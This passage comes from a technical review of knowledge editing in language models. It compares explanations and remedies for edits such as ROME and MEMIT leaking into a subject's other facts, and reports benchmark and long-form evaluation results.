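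The table shows how often the mask put the original answer back ahead of the target on unseen edits, and how often it restored the unedited model's most likely word. For MEMIT, the share of weights removed is the share within the one layer that has a mask.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Edits reversed | Top word restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
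| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B on ten relations absent from training. A single mask can't contain the original answers to thousands of unseen questions, so the model must still have been able to retrieve those answers. This is good evidence that the edits suppress old facts rather than erase them.

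*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* supports the same conclusion from another direction.

The 2025 paper examined edited models that revert to the original fact under certain prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and other models edited with ROME and MEMIT, some attention heads in later layers still carried information about the old fact to the last position. Disabling these heads partly prevented the models from reverting, which is causal evidence that the heads were involved. Later attention can therefore carry the old fact as well as the new one.

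### Is excess attention how edits succeed?

Holmov and colleagues also support their claim about attention by measuring how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs added to the target's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution rose from 0.13 for original facts in the unedited model to 4.55 for edited facts. Attention contributions rose sharply in later layers, while later MLP contributions changed much less. The mask removed most of the increase in attention contributions.

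These are contributions, not attention weights. In the earlier numerical example, the subject's contribution grew fivefold while its weight stayed at 0.2. Even without drift, a stronger signal at the edited layer can increase the subject's contribution, and a mask that weakens the signal there would reduce the contribution again.

The comparison is also biased towards a large increase, because GPT-2 XL gave its original facts an average probability of 4.5% and the edited facts 87%. Attention is the only way for information at the subject to reach the final token, so it has to carry the extra support for the target. Comparing the edits with facts to which the unedited model already gave 87% probability would show whether the edits' attention contributions are unusual.

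*The Anatomy of an Edit* applied a similar decomposition to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, and middle-to-late attention layers again accounted for most of the shift towards the new answer. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. This is another reason for caution, because a rise in attention contributions may simply accompany any successful change of answer.

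The second result is that editing success in GPT-2 XL fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits need the mechanism to succeed. But the mask was trained to make edits fail, and it does this by setting whole weights to zero, which removes their original values as well as any change from the edit. Only 18% of the weights it removes had received large updates. The mask may therefore work mainly by disturbing the layer's ordinary output in a way that counteracts edits, rather than by removing a component that all edits share.

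ROME's formula also assumes that the model uses the whole matrix. If a mask zeroes a tenth of the entries when the model runs, the layer no longer returns exactly v* for the subject key. A useful control would be a mask that disturbs the layer's output equally but was not trained against edits. With the original mask applied, 38% of edits still succeeded, so the masked weights were not strictly necessary.

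Wang and colleagues' results, however, suggest that edits can succeed with much less attention drift than ROME normally produces. About half of their GPT-2 XL edits worked well when the search could not train the attention weights, and ROME's efficacy in GPT-J stayed above 99% with SADR, their penalty on drift. Some drift may have remained in both cases, so these results don't rule out a role for it.

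Holmov and colleagues didn't run same-subject or distractor tests. Their results help explain how an edit changes the answer it was meant to change, but they are only indirect evidence about why it changes other answers.

### An edit with two possible meanings

The fourth explanation again concerns the search. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, start from the premise that training data constrain a language model's predictions only for the texts they contain. Two models can fit the same data perfectly and still complete other texts differently, and nothing in the data favours one over the other.

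An edit request contains a single fact, so, like ROME's objective, it doesn't favour a selective edit over one that leaks. The rest of the method, such as which layer it changes and how it searches, determines which kind of edit results. ROME and MEMIT restrict the change to the subject's representation, which is compatible both with updating only the relation r for the subject s and with producing the new object o* whenever s appears.

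Ye and colleagues tested newer models on EVOKE, one edit at a time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edit target was more probable than the right answer, so lower is better.

| Model | Same subject, unedited | Same subject, ROME | Same subject, MEMIT | Neighbourhood, unedited | Neighbourhood, ROME | Neighbourhood, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 12.9 | 96.3 | 89.1 | 24.9 | 30.8 | 34.9 |
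| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 57.4 | 72.9 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 50.9 | 70.3 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3 | 67.3 | 75.3 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 18.6 |

After MEMIT edits, the three larger models preferred the target on 70% to 75% of questions about the subject's other relations. ROME did somewhat better but still failed on at least half of them. Ye and colleagues also ran the models as chatbots, and the models often used the edited facts sensibly in longer answers.

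Other results fit the ambiguity argument more specifically. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT all inserted at least 99% of the facts, but the target won on 88% of same-subject questions after fine-tuning and 26% after MEND. Success on the edit prompt therefore didn't determine how the edit affected other prompts, although MEND also generalised less well to paraphrases.

Ye and colleagues then changed only how MEMIT searches for the subject vector, lowering the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25. Both searches met the goal of inserting the fact, but they produced different vectors with different side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the usual settings produced subject vectors much longer than normal ones, even after MEMIT limited their size. The slower search kept them in the normal range. It also leaked less than a variant of MEMIT designed to prevent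 overfitting.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that vector length hardly predicts leakage, but they compared edits made with the same settings, whose vectors may not have differed much in length. Ye and colleagues compared different settings, and a slower search may change the vector's direction as well as its length.

The ambiguity argument explains why leakage is possible but not why it is so common, because it applies to any training on limited data, including methods that leak much less. It resembles the overfitting account because Ye, Mengqi Zhang and Shu Wu co-wrote both papers. The later paper adds a reason why fitting the edit better can't solve the problem on its own.

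### Experiments that would separate the explanations

*ALOE* (2026) divides an edit into two problems: what to add (the write problem) and which hidden states should receive it (the address problem). In ROME, the subject key determines the address, and the value vector is what the edit writes. All four explanations are consistent with the address being too broad. Zhang et al. and Ye et al. explain why the search for a value vector produces an unselective one, while Wang et al. and Holmov et al. explain how later layers carry its effect to the answer. The first two explanations are compatible with drift, because a poorly constrained search could well produce a vector that attracts too much attention.

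Researchers disagree about whether an edit needs attention drift to work. They could settle this by restoring the edited model's original attention weights on both the edit prompt and other prompts about the same subject. If Holmov and colleagues are right and excess attention means higher weights, the edit should fail along with the leak. If the edit still works but the leak shrinks, drift is largely avoidable. If both remain, the altered content is enough to produce them. Wang and colleagues' repair experiment shows what happens to the leak, but they don't report the effect on the edited fact.

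A second experiment would measure drift in edits that leak less for other reasons, such as training with extra facts about the subject or a lower learning rate. If a poorly constrained search causes leakage through drift, the drift should shrink along with the leak. If only the leak shrinks, the improvement must come from what attention reads.

A third test would be to change the subject's key. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that ROME's successors still assume the model reads the subject from earlier text and predicts the answer to its right. Diffusion language models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so a relation that follows the subject can affect the subject's key. If an edit to such a model had a much lower gain on questions about other relations, leakage should fall even with an unselective value vector. But the relation would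 have to change the key considerably, because ordinary models still leak on prompts that put the relation before the subject.

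## Attempts to confine the edit to one relation

Researchers have tried to stop the leak by changing how the search chooses the value vector, moving the edit to another token, protecting other keys from the update, and adding a gate that applies the edit only to selected prompts. SADR and Learn the Inference, two remedies that leave ROME's edit at the subject's last token, recovered less than a third of what ROME had lost on same-subject tests in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and GPT-NeoX. Moving or gating the edit can produce much larger gains but has other drawbacks.

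### Penalising excess attention to the subject

Wang and colleagues traced much of the leak to attention drift, so their remedy adds a penalty on drift to the search for the value vector. They call it Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). The search minimises L(z) + γL_SADR(z), where L(z) is ROME's own objective, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and

L_SADR(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₗ Σ_(h in Hₗ) KL(A(l, h, Sⱼ) ‖ A_z(l, h, Sⱼ))

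Here Sⱼ is the edit prompt preceded by the j-th random prefix. A(l, h, Sⱼ) denotes the final token's attention weights in head h of layer l of the unedited model, and A_z denotes the same weights with the candidate vector z in place. The set Hₗ contains only the heads in layer l that, with z in place, attend to the subject's last token more than any head in that layer does in the unedited model.

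Suppose the highest attention weight on the subject in a layer was 0.3 before the edit. A head whose weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4 is penalised, but one that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 is not, even though its weight has grown fivefold. Wang and colleagues also tried penalising every head, but this made edits both less successful and less specific across the values of γ they tested. Some shift of attention therefore seems to help the edit without doing much harm.

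ROME lowered GPT-J's same-subject score from 79.7% to 11.9% and its distractor score from 62.0% to 30.4%. Adding SADR raised these scores to 27.8% and 49.4%, recovering 23% of the same-subject loss and 60% of the distractor loss. SADR lowered the paraphrase score from 99.6% to 96.4% and hardly changed efficacy. In Llama-3-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, it recovered about 29% of the same-subject loss and just over half of the distractor loss.

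SADR also improved both scores for MEMIT and PMET in all three models, though sometimes only slightly. With MEMIT in GPT-NeoX, the distractor score rose from 16.2% to 18.5%, still far below the unedited model's 58.3%. In the same model, ROME had lowered the fluency score from 619 to 580, and SADR raised it back to 620. This score drops when generated text becomes repetitive.

SADR helps less on same-subject prompts, which is surprising because restoring attention weights in Wang and colleagues' experiment had reduced the target's probability more on those prompts. That experiment changed attention on the test prompts, whereas SADR's penalty uses only the edit prompt. A head that retrieves people's professions may attend little to the name in the edit prompt "Spike Hughes originates from", so the penalty would not reflect how strongly the new vector attracts that head when the prompt is about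 his profession.

Wang and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of weakening ROME's edits in GPT-J by varying the number of search steps, the learning rate and the weight of the essence penalty. SADR gave a better trade-off between editing success and specificity than any of these changes.

### Imitating a model that has read the fact

Cohen and colleagues found that an unedited model often handles a new fact well when the prompt states it. Zhang and colleagues based a remedy on this ability, called Learn the Inference (LTI). LTI runs the unedited model on a reference prompt that states the new fact before the question, such as "Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs. Microsoft is founded by". It then searches for a value vector that makes the edited model behave similarly on the question alone.

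The objective is a weighted sum of three terms:

- The subject term compares the two models' vectors at the subject's last token, in a layer above the edited one. The second "Microsoft" in the reference prompt comes after the new fact, so its vector can already contain that fact.
- The output term is the KL divergence between the two models' next-word probabilities at the end of the prompt.
- The new-fact term comes from ROME and rewards a high probability for the edit target, averaged over random prefixes.

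With ROME in GPT-J, LTI raised the same-subject score from 6.8% to 28.4% and the distractor score from 32.6% to 49.7%, while the paraphrase score fell from 99.3% to 96.3%. On same-subject prompts, LTI removed most of the target's advantage over the right answer but did not fully restore the right answer's probability. The target's average probability fell from 54.2% to 10.2%, but the right answer's rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%, half of the unedited model's 7.0%.

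Multi-hop questions show a similar pattern. The right answer was more probable than the edit target on 69.8% of them with LTI, compared with 34.9% with ordinary ROME, but the right answer's average probability fell from 18.0% with ROME to 17.2% with LTI.

Zhang and colleagues tested LTI with one term removed at a time. The results were about as bad as ordinary ROME's without the output term, and between ROME's and the full method's without the subject term. The output term favours edits that leave the model only as confident as the unedited model is after reading the fact, so the search is less likely to push the target towards certainty. Part of LTI's benefit may come from this limit on confidence and not from imitating how the model retrieves a fact.

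Results from Ye and colleagues fit this explanation. Their slower search for MEMIT changes only a few settings and adds no reference prompt or loss terms, yet it beat MEMIT with LTI. They argue that ordinary optimisation settings can override the constraints researchers build into an editor.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that SADR beats changes to ROME's settings, because the two groups used different editors and models, and Ye and colleagues compared their search with LTI, not SADR. A fair test of any remedy would compare it with a well-tuned version of the method it is meant to improve.

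### Training on other facts about the subject

A more direct remedy, which Zhang and colleagues call specificity augmentation, adds the subject's other facts to the search for the value vector. That single vector then has to produce the new fact while keeping the old ones.

Specificity augmentation had reduced overfitting in MEMIT, but when Zhang and colleagues compared it with LTI, using ROME for both, LTI did better on all four of EVOKE's overfitting tests. Unlike LTI, specificity augmentation also requires a list of other facts for every subject. The model must already give these facts correctly, because otherwise they become additional edits. Ye and colleagues object that the extra data and computation defeat the purpose of an edit meant to need little of either.

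Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, use the subject's other facts differently. For each edit, their method, JNO, collects related facts that should change and others that should stay the same. If a player changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change but the player's nationality should not. JNO then chooses the value vectors vᵢ for all the changing facts together by minimising

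Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ_(i<j) sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes the new answers probable. The second limits the size of each change, where dᵢ is the highest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and the key of any fact that should stay the same. The third pulls two value vectors together when their keys are close, because sᵢⱼ is then large. When two new facts are about the same subject, the third term favours a shared value vector, as in MEMIT-Merge.

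The facts that should stay the same affect this objective only through dᵢ, and no term measures whether the model still recalls them correctly. If such a fact concerns the edited subject and the relation follows the name, its key is identical to the edited fact's key and dᵢ is 1. The penalty on the size of the change is then twice what it would be for an unrelated key, so JNO protects the subject's other facts mainly by making the edit smaller.

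Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how large a change can be if it must leave the other fact's output exactly as it was:

‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖ ≤ B‖kᵢ‖√(1 − dᵢ²)

where B is the largest permitted size of the weight update. When dᵢ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, which leaves no room for an edit.

JNO was tested on 839 edits from RippleEdits' popular set, applied in successive batches of ten. The table gives Relation Specificity, RippleEdits' same-subject score, as a percentage. AlphaEdit and SUIT are designed to protect other knowledge by restricting the update.

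| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.0 | 39.7 | 31.8 | 50.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.1 | 43.5 | 55.7 | 58.2 | 72.4 |

JNO scored highest in all three models. In Llama-3-8B, removing the penalty on the size of the change lowered its score from 72.4% to 56.1%, close to AlphaEdit's 55.7%. JNO changes the weights with AlphaEdit's formula, so nearly all of its advantage over AlphaEdit in that model depends on the penalty.

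In Llama-3-8B, 96.2% of edits succeeded with JNO, compared with 99.2% with AlphaEdit. Much of this difference comes from a safety check that rejected 3.7% of the edits before they were applied to the weights. Without the check, 98.9% of edits succeeded and Relation Specificity was 66.5%, still well above AlphaEdit's.

These scores may not apply to ordinary single edits, because Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts and had the older methods edit them as a batch. Several of those edits could share a subject key and interfere with each other, which would put ROME and MEMIT at a disadvantage. JNO also depends on finding suitable facts. In a check of 200 edits from each of three datasets, about 90% of the collected sets of facts were free of errors and conflicts.

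### Moving the edit to the relation

All of these remedies still edit at a token that the model processes before the relation. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu and colleagues moved the edit to the last token of the relation, such as "in" in "The Louvre is located in". This token can attend to both the subject and the relation, so its key can depend on both. They call the method RETS, short for relation-focused editing with subject constraints.

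They chose the position by repeating causal tracing with noise on the relation's words instead of the subject's. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a state at the last relation token raised the right answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. They then examined which words the vector at that token promoted in each layer. Words suited to the relation became more common among them up to about layer 36 of 48, so they made the edit there. In GPT-J they used layer 18 of 28.

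RETS uses ROME's update formula with the new key and replaces C with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ, where Kᵣ holds keys from the same position in prompts about other subjects. This constraint gives less weight to whatever those keys have in common, which is meant to stop the edit from affecting other subjects. The table shows results with and without the constraint. All values except fluency are percentages.

| Model and method | R-Specificity | Neighbourhood | Paraphrase | Fluency |
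|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 100.0 | 78.6 | 24.1 | 626.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 41.1 | 76.0 | 96.4 | 622.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without constraint | 86.9 | 35.1 | 67.2 | 626.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 78.5 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 577.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 100.0 | 83.7 | 15.3 | 621.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 48.5 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 620.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS without constraint | 90.7 | 23.7 | 82.0 | 618.1 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 83.3 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 542.4 |

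Without the constraint, moving the edit replaces one kind of leakage with another. At "Louvre", the key identifies the museum but not which fact about it is requested. At the final "in", the keys for "The Louvre is located in" and "The Colosseum is located in" are similar because both prompts are about location. An edit there therefore has low gain on a prompt about the Louvre's architect but high gain on one about the Colosseum's location. In GPT-2 XL, R-Specificity more than doubles while the neighbourhood score falls by more than half.

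The constraint can partly correct this because the later key still contains some information about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the constraint restores 33.5 points on the neighbourhood test but lowers R-Specificity by 8.4 points.

The lower paraphrase scores also follow from the new position. Rewording "is located in" as "stands in" replaces the words from which RETS takes its key. ROME's key changes little, because the name "Louvre" stays the same.

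The drop in fluency has a different cause, since it appears only with the constraint. Perhaps the constraint makes the gain depend on the small part of the key that is specific to the subject. Ordinary tokens whose keys share that part would then receive more of the edit, which could disrupt the generated text.

RETS corrected the error in the Messi example. After it changed his native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL still named FC Barcelona as his club. Overall, however, RETS mostly replaces some errors with others. Its average score across efficacy, paraphrase, neighbourhood and R-Specificity is higher than ROME's in GPT-2 XL (79.7 to 78.4) but lower in GPT-J (80.7 to 81.7).

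The main results include no distractor test, and RETS might do badly on one. If a sentence about Darrieux's mother tongue came before a question about Montesquieu's native language, the last token of the question would encode a similar relation and could also attend to Darrieux's name.

### Protecting other subjects' keys

AlphaEdit and SUIT keep the edit at the subject and try to prevent it from affecting other keys. AlphaEdit uses a projection matrix P that maps protected keys to zero or close to it. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give its update as

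RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the changes they need, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits, while I is the identity matrix. For a single edit with none before it, the gain becomes

g(k) = k*ᵀPk / (1 + k*ᵀPk*)

If k is a protected key, Pk is zero and so is the gain. This can protect facts about the Colosseum from an edit about the Louvre. But questions about the Louvre's architect and its location share a key at "Louvre", so both have the same gain whatever P is. If the key from the architect question were added to the protected set, Pk* would also be zero, which would cancel the edit. Other facts about the Louvre can be protected only when the relation comes before the name and changes the key, and even then the protection may be incomplete.

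SUIT uses AlphaEdit's formula but changes how it computes the key and the value. Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects, found the directions these keys have most in common, and removed them from k*, leaving the part that is more specific to the edited subject. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still gave the true answer on 74.2% of the neighbourhood prompts it had answered correctly before, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit and 28.2% for MEMIT. This is a large improvement, but neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects, so they don't measure leakage into other prompts about the edited subject.

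SUIT's change to the value could help with other relations. It changes the subject's residual-stream vector h only along two directions of unit length, w₁ and w₂. Moving along w₁ favours the new object, and moving against w₂ weakens the old one. The edited vector is

h* = h + (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

If the two directions are perpendicular, which a penalty encourages, this swaps the amounts of w₁ and w₂ in h without changing h's length. It therefore avoids the overlong subject vectors that Ye and colleagues found in ordinary MEMIT edits.

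Park and colleagues also made 100 single edits from RippleEdits' popular set. Relation Specificity was 59.7% for AlphaEdit, 50.0% for SUIT and 22.0% for MEMIT. SUIT scored lower than AlphaEdit even though it protects other subjects much better, so the two methods' lead over MEMIT is only weak evidence that protecting other subjects' keys also protects the edited subject's other facts.

MEMIT may also have failed more broadly in this experiment. It scored 13.1% on a test of whether the new fact carries over to the subject's other names, while AlphaEdit and SUIT both scored 100%. If too much leakage were MEMIT's only fault, it should have done well on that test.

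Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Compared with MEMIT, AlphaEdit scored 12 points higher in Llama-3-8B and 2 points higher in GPT-J, but 8 points lower in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. SUIT beat AlphaEdit in all three models, the reverse of what Park and colleagues found. Because the results are so inconsistent, any benefit for the subject's other relations more likely comes from the size or direction of the change than from the protected keys.

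### Gating the edit

Another way to separate questions about the same subject is to decide from the prompt whether to apply the edit. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing the model's original weights. For each edit, it uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they give the old or new object. In an edit to the company linked to the Apple A5 chip, for example, one sentence names Apple and the other names Google. REACT uses the model's internal states on these pairs to compute a direction that represents the change. While the model runs, a classifier decides whether to add that direction to the hidden states. The internal state it examines can reflect the relation as well as the subject, whereas the subject key often cannot reflect the relation.

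On EVOKE's same-subject test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 98.2% with REACT and 21.4% with MEMIT. Its distractor scores were 74.3% with REACT and 26.0% with MEMIT. REACT inserted slightly fewer facts, 95.6% against 99.8%, but did better on paraphrases, 82.2% against 52.3%. This paraphrase test requires the new answer to be the model's first choice, so the scores are lower than in CounterFact's two-word comparison. For each model, training REACT took 12 GPU hours for the classifier and 40 for the rest of the system.

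The same-subject score still makes REACT look more selective than it is, because the score compares the right answer's probability only with the edit target's. After REACT's edits, the target's probability on these prompts averaged zero, but the right answer's averaged only 30.0%. With GRACE, an editor that stores edits separately, the right answer averaged 56.1%. GRACE succeeded on just 1% of paraphrases, so it probably left most other prompts unchanged, and its 56.1% should be close to the unedited model's figure. REACT therefore seems to change many of the subject's other answers without moving them towards the target.

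Using a detector to decide when an edit applies doesn't guarantee that the edit affects only one relation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* introduces MEGA, which changes attention outputs and the residual stream in middle and late layers, but only when a detector classifies the prompt as related to the edit. On CounterFact, MEGA scored 93% on paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 91% in Llama-2-7B, compared with 80% and 81% for ROME. But on RippleEdits' popular set, its Relation Specificity was 32% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in Llama-2-7B, compared with 27% and 53% for ROME. Each test used 120 edits. The detector may often classify other questions about the edited subject as related, in which case it would offer little protection against this leak.

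In the same experiments, putting the new fact in the prompt gave Llama-2-7B a Relation Specificity of 86%, far higher than any editing method achieved, but the new fact carried over to the subject's other names in only 5% of cases.

### Same-subject gains and paraphrase losses

A remedy can reduce leakage simply by weakening the edit, so its same-subject score means little without its paraphrase score. Zhang and colleagues showed this with FT-L by varying how much the weights could change. Looser limits improved the paraphrase score but worsened overfitting.

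But a small loss on paraphrases may be acceptable, because some of ROME's paraphrase successes may come from leakage. Wang and colleagues prefer 97% generalisation with stable edits to 100% with serious damage to other facts.

The trade-off varies between models, even within one study. When Wang and colleagues added SADR to MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gained 18 points on same-subject prompts and lost less than one on paraphrases, while GPT-J gained 9 points and lost more than two. REACT and JNO improved both scores, but REACT requires extensive training and JNO needs a set of related facts for each edit.

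The table gives scores in per cent and changes in percentage points. Each row compares two methods from one study. Scores from different studies are not comparable because the tests differ. For JNO, REACT and MEGA, the two scores come from different datasets.

| Model | Comparison | Same-subject score | Change | Paraphrase score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME → ROME with SADR | 11.9 → 27.8 | +16 | 99.6 → 96.4 | −3 |
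| GPT-J | MEMIT → MEMIT with SADR | 25.8 → 34.7 | +9 | 95.5 → 93.2 | −2 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME → ROME with SADR | 29.4 → 47.7 | +18 | 99.5 → 96.9 | −3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT → MEMIT with SADR | 17.4 → 35.4 | +18 | 99.5 → 98.9 | −1 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME → ROME with LTI | 21.8 → 30.8 | +9 | 96.3 → 92.1 | −4 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT → MEMIT with LTI | 26.0 → 38.2 | +12 | 92.7 → 90.2 | −3 |
| GPT-J | ROME → ROME with LTI | 6.8 → 28.4 | +22 | 99.3 → 96.3 | −3 |
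| GPT-J | MEMIT → MEMIT with LTI | 17.7 → 29.9 | +12 | 95.2 → 91.0 | −4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME → RETS | 41.1 → 78.5 | +37 | 96.4 → 71.5 | −25 |
| GPT-J | ROME → RETS | 48.5 → 83.3 | +35 | 99.0 → 74.2 | −25 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit → JNO | 43.6 → 65.6 | +22 | 95.9 → 97.7 | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MEMIT → REACT | 21.4 → 98.2 | +77 | 52.3 → 82.2 | +30 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME → MEGA | 27 → 32 | +5 | 80 → 93 | +13 |
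| Llama-2-7B | ROME → MEGA | 53 → 33 | −20 | 81 → 91 | +10 |

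## Leakage in long passages and in chat

The tests so far score only the first few tokens after a short prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues left longer texts and conversations to future work. Later studies found that models edited with ROME or MEMIT contradict many other facts about the subject when they write whole passages. In chat, newer models often use an edited fact correctly when a question depends on it. There is much less evidence about whether the edit leaks into chat answers that don't depend on that fact.

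### Scores and written answers

A model's score on a fixed answer may be a poor measure of what it would write. Liu, Xu and colleagues had the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 zsRE questions freely, and another model judged that about a third of the answers agreed with the dataset's. On those questions, Llama passed the usual strict test, which requires every token of the reference answer to be the model's first choice, 0.5% of the time. A more lenient test gives the model the correct earlier tokens and measures the share of the answer's tokens that it ranks first. Llama scored 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on the others, so this test barely distinguished the two groups.

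Supplying the correct tokens also makes edits look more successful. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success fell for every editing method when models had to continue from their own output, because an early mistake affects everything that follows.

Long texts also give an edit more chances to leak. Each time the model writes the subject's full name, the edit acts again at the name's last token, and the altered vector can affect every later word. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some edited models often produce the edit target when they see the subject's name.

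### Articles about the edited subject

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales et al., 2024) tests each edit by asking the edited model for two articles, one about the edited subject and one about a related subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, one prompt requests an article about the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other requests an article about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. The prompts list the properties to cover but not their values, and the model writes each article without seeing the other. The researchers chose each related subject by searching Wikidata for the one that shared the most properties with both the edited subject and the original object.

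Graduate students rated 12 sets of articles on a seven-point scale for qualities such as how far each article reflected the new fact and whether most of the old facts were still true in it. Some articles came from Llama-2-7B-chat, before or after ROME edits, and the researchers wrote others as if the edits were true. The students often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, they scored 0.35 overall, 0.55 on the new fact, 0.21 on old facts and about zero on whether an article contradicted itself.

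For the larger experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model on ratings from GPT-4 and the students. They also trained a classifier to judge whether an article supports or contradicts a statement. The classifier matched human labels 85% of the time. They then tested 300 edits, 100 from CounterFact and 200 from zsRE.

The table shows automatic ratings, where 7 is best, for CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. The locality score is a percentage measured on short prompts about other subjects. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights.

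| Method | Locality | New fact, subject article | Old facts, subject article | Old facts, related article | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 73 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| MEND | 92 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| ROME | 94 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| MEMIT | 96 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| IKE | 52 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

ROME and MEMIT lower the old-facts rating for the subject article by about 2.5 points. The edited models' articles still read naturally, so garbled text alone does not explain the drop. In GPT-J it could, because ROME lowers the naturalness rating from 5.8 to 2.8.

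### Factual drift

Rosati and colleagues use "factual drift" to mean an increase in the share of true statements that an article contradicts after an edit. Using a classifier, they found more drift with ROME and MEMIT than with the unedited model or the other methods. The ratings in the table rank the methods less clearly. Constrained fine-tuning did as badly as ROME on old facts, and MEND and IKE preserved the old facts but seldom inserted the new one.

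Rosati and colleagues' zsRE edits replaced true answers with false ones in Llama-2-7B-chat. They allow a fairer comparison because IKE and ROME reflected the new fact about equally well, with ratings of 5.4 and 5.3. The old-facts rating for the subject article was 3.2 for the unedited model, 2.9 with IKE and 1.9 with ROME. A model can therefore adopt a new fact in a long article and lose far fewer old ones than it does with ROME.

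Factual drift is broader than leakage because it includes changes that follow from the edit. Under the students' instructions, "The Eiffel Tower is located in France" counts as an old fact, so an article that correctly follows the edit and places the tower in Italy gets a lower rating. In the related article, moving the Champ de Mars to Rome likewise fits the edit but contradicts the old facts about the park.

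The articles written by people reflected the edits and still got the highest ratings for old facts, so the edits did not require most of the drift. However, the writers had a list of the true facts, while the models had to recall them.

After a MEMIT edit that placed the writer Paul Guimard's birth in Russia, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote an article that described him as a cosplayer born in 1985, although nothing about a Russian birthplace suggests cosplay. Yet in a related article about the author Benoîte Groult, the same edited model listed Guimard among her friends who were writers and intellectuals. A short test that compared only "writer" with "Russia" could have missed the cosplayer error, because the model's answer was neither.

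The example comes from a review of the lowest-rated articles, so it shows a kind of failure but not how often it happens. In another case from that review, a MEMIT edit to GPT-J made the actress Jeanne Moreau Polish, and the model then also gave her teacher, Denis d'Inès, a Polish birthplace. An edit can affect the rest of an article about someone else once the edited subject's name appears, whether in the prompt, as in one of the researchers' samples, or in the model's own text.

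### How well short tests predict drift

Short-prompt scores hardly predicted whether a model would keep the old facts in an article. Their correlations with the ratings for old facts and for internal consistency ranged from −0.08 to 0.05. Their correlations with the ratings for reflecting the new fact were slightly higher, from 0.10 to 0.17.

The table shows the same mismatch, with IKE having by far the worst locality score but nearly the best old-facts ratings, while MEMIT has the best locality score but loses many old facts. Rosati and colleagues suggest that short tests mostly measure which words tend to occur together, whereas an article has to stay consistent over many sentences.

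A simpler explanation is that the short tests covered different facts: the edit itself, paraphrases, other subjects and consequences of the edit, but not the subject's unrelated facts. These results therefore confirm that we can learn little about the edited subject from a good locality score, but they don't show whether a same-subject test such as EVOKE's would predict drift. The noisy ratings would weaken any correlation, though probably not enough to hide a strong one.

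### Questions that depend on the new fact

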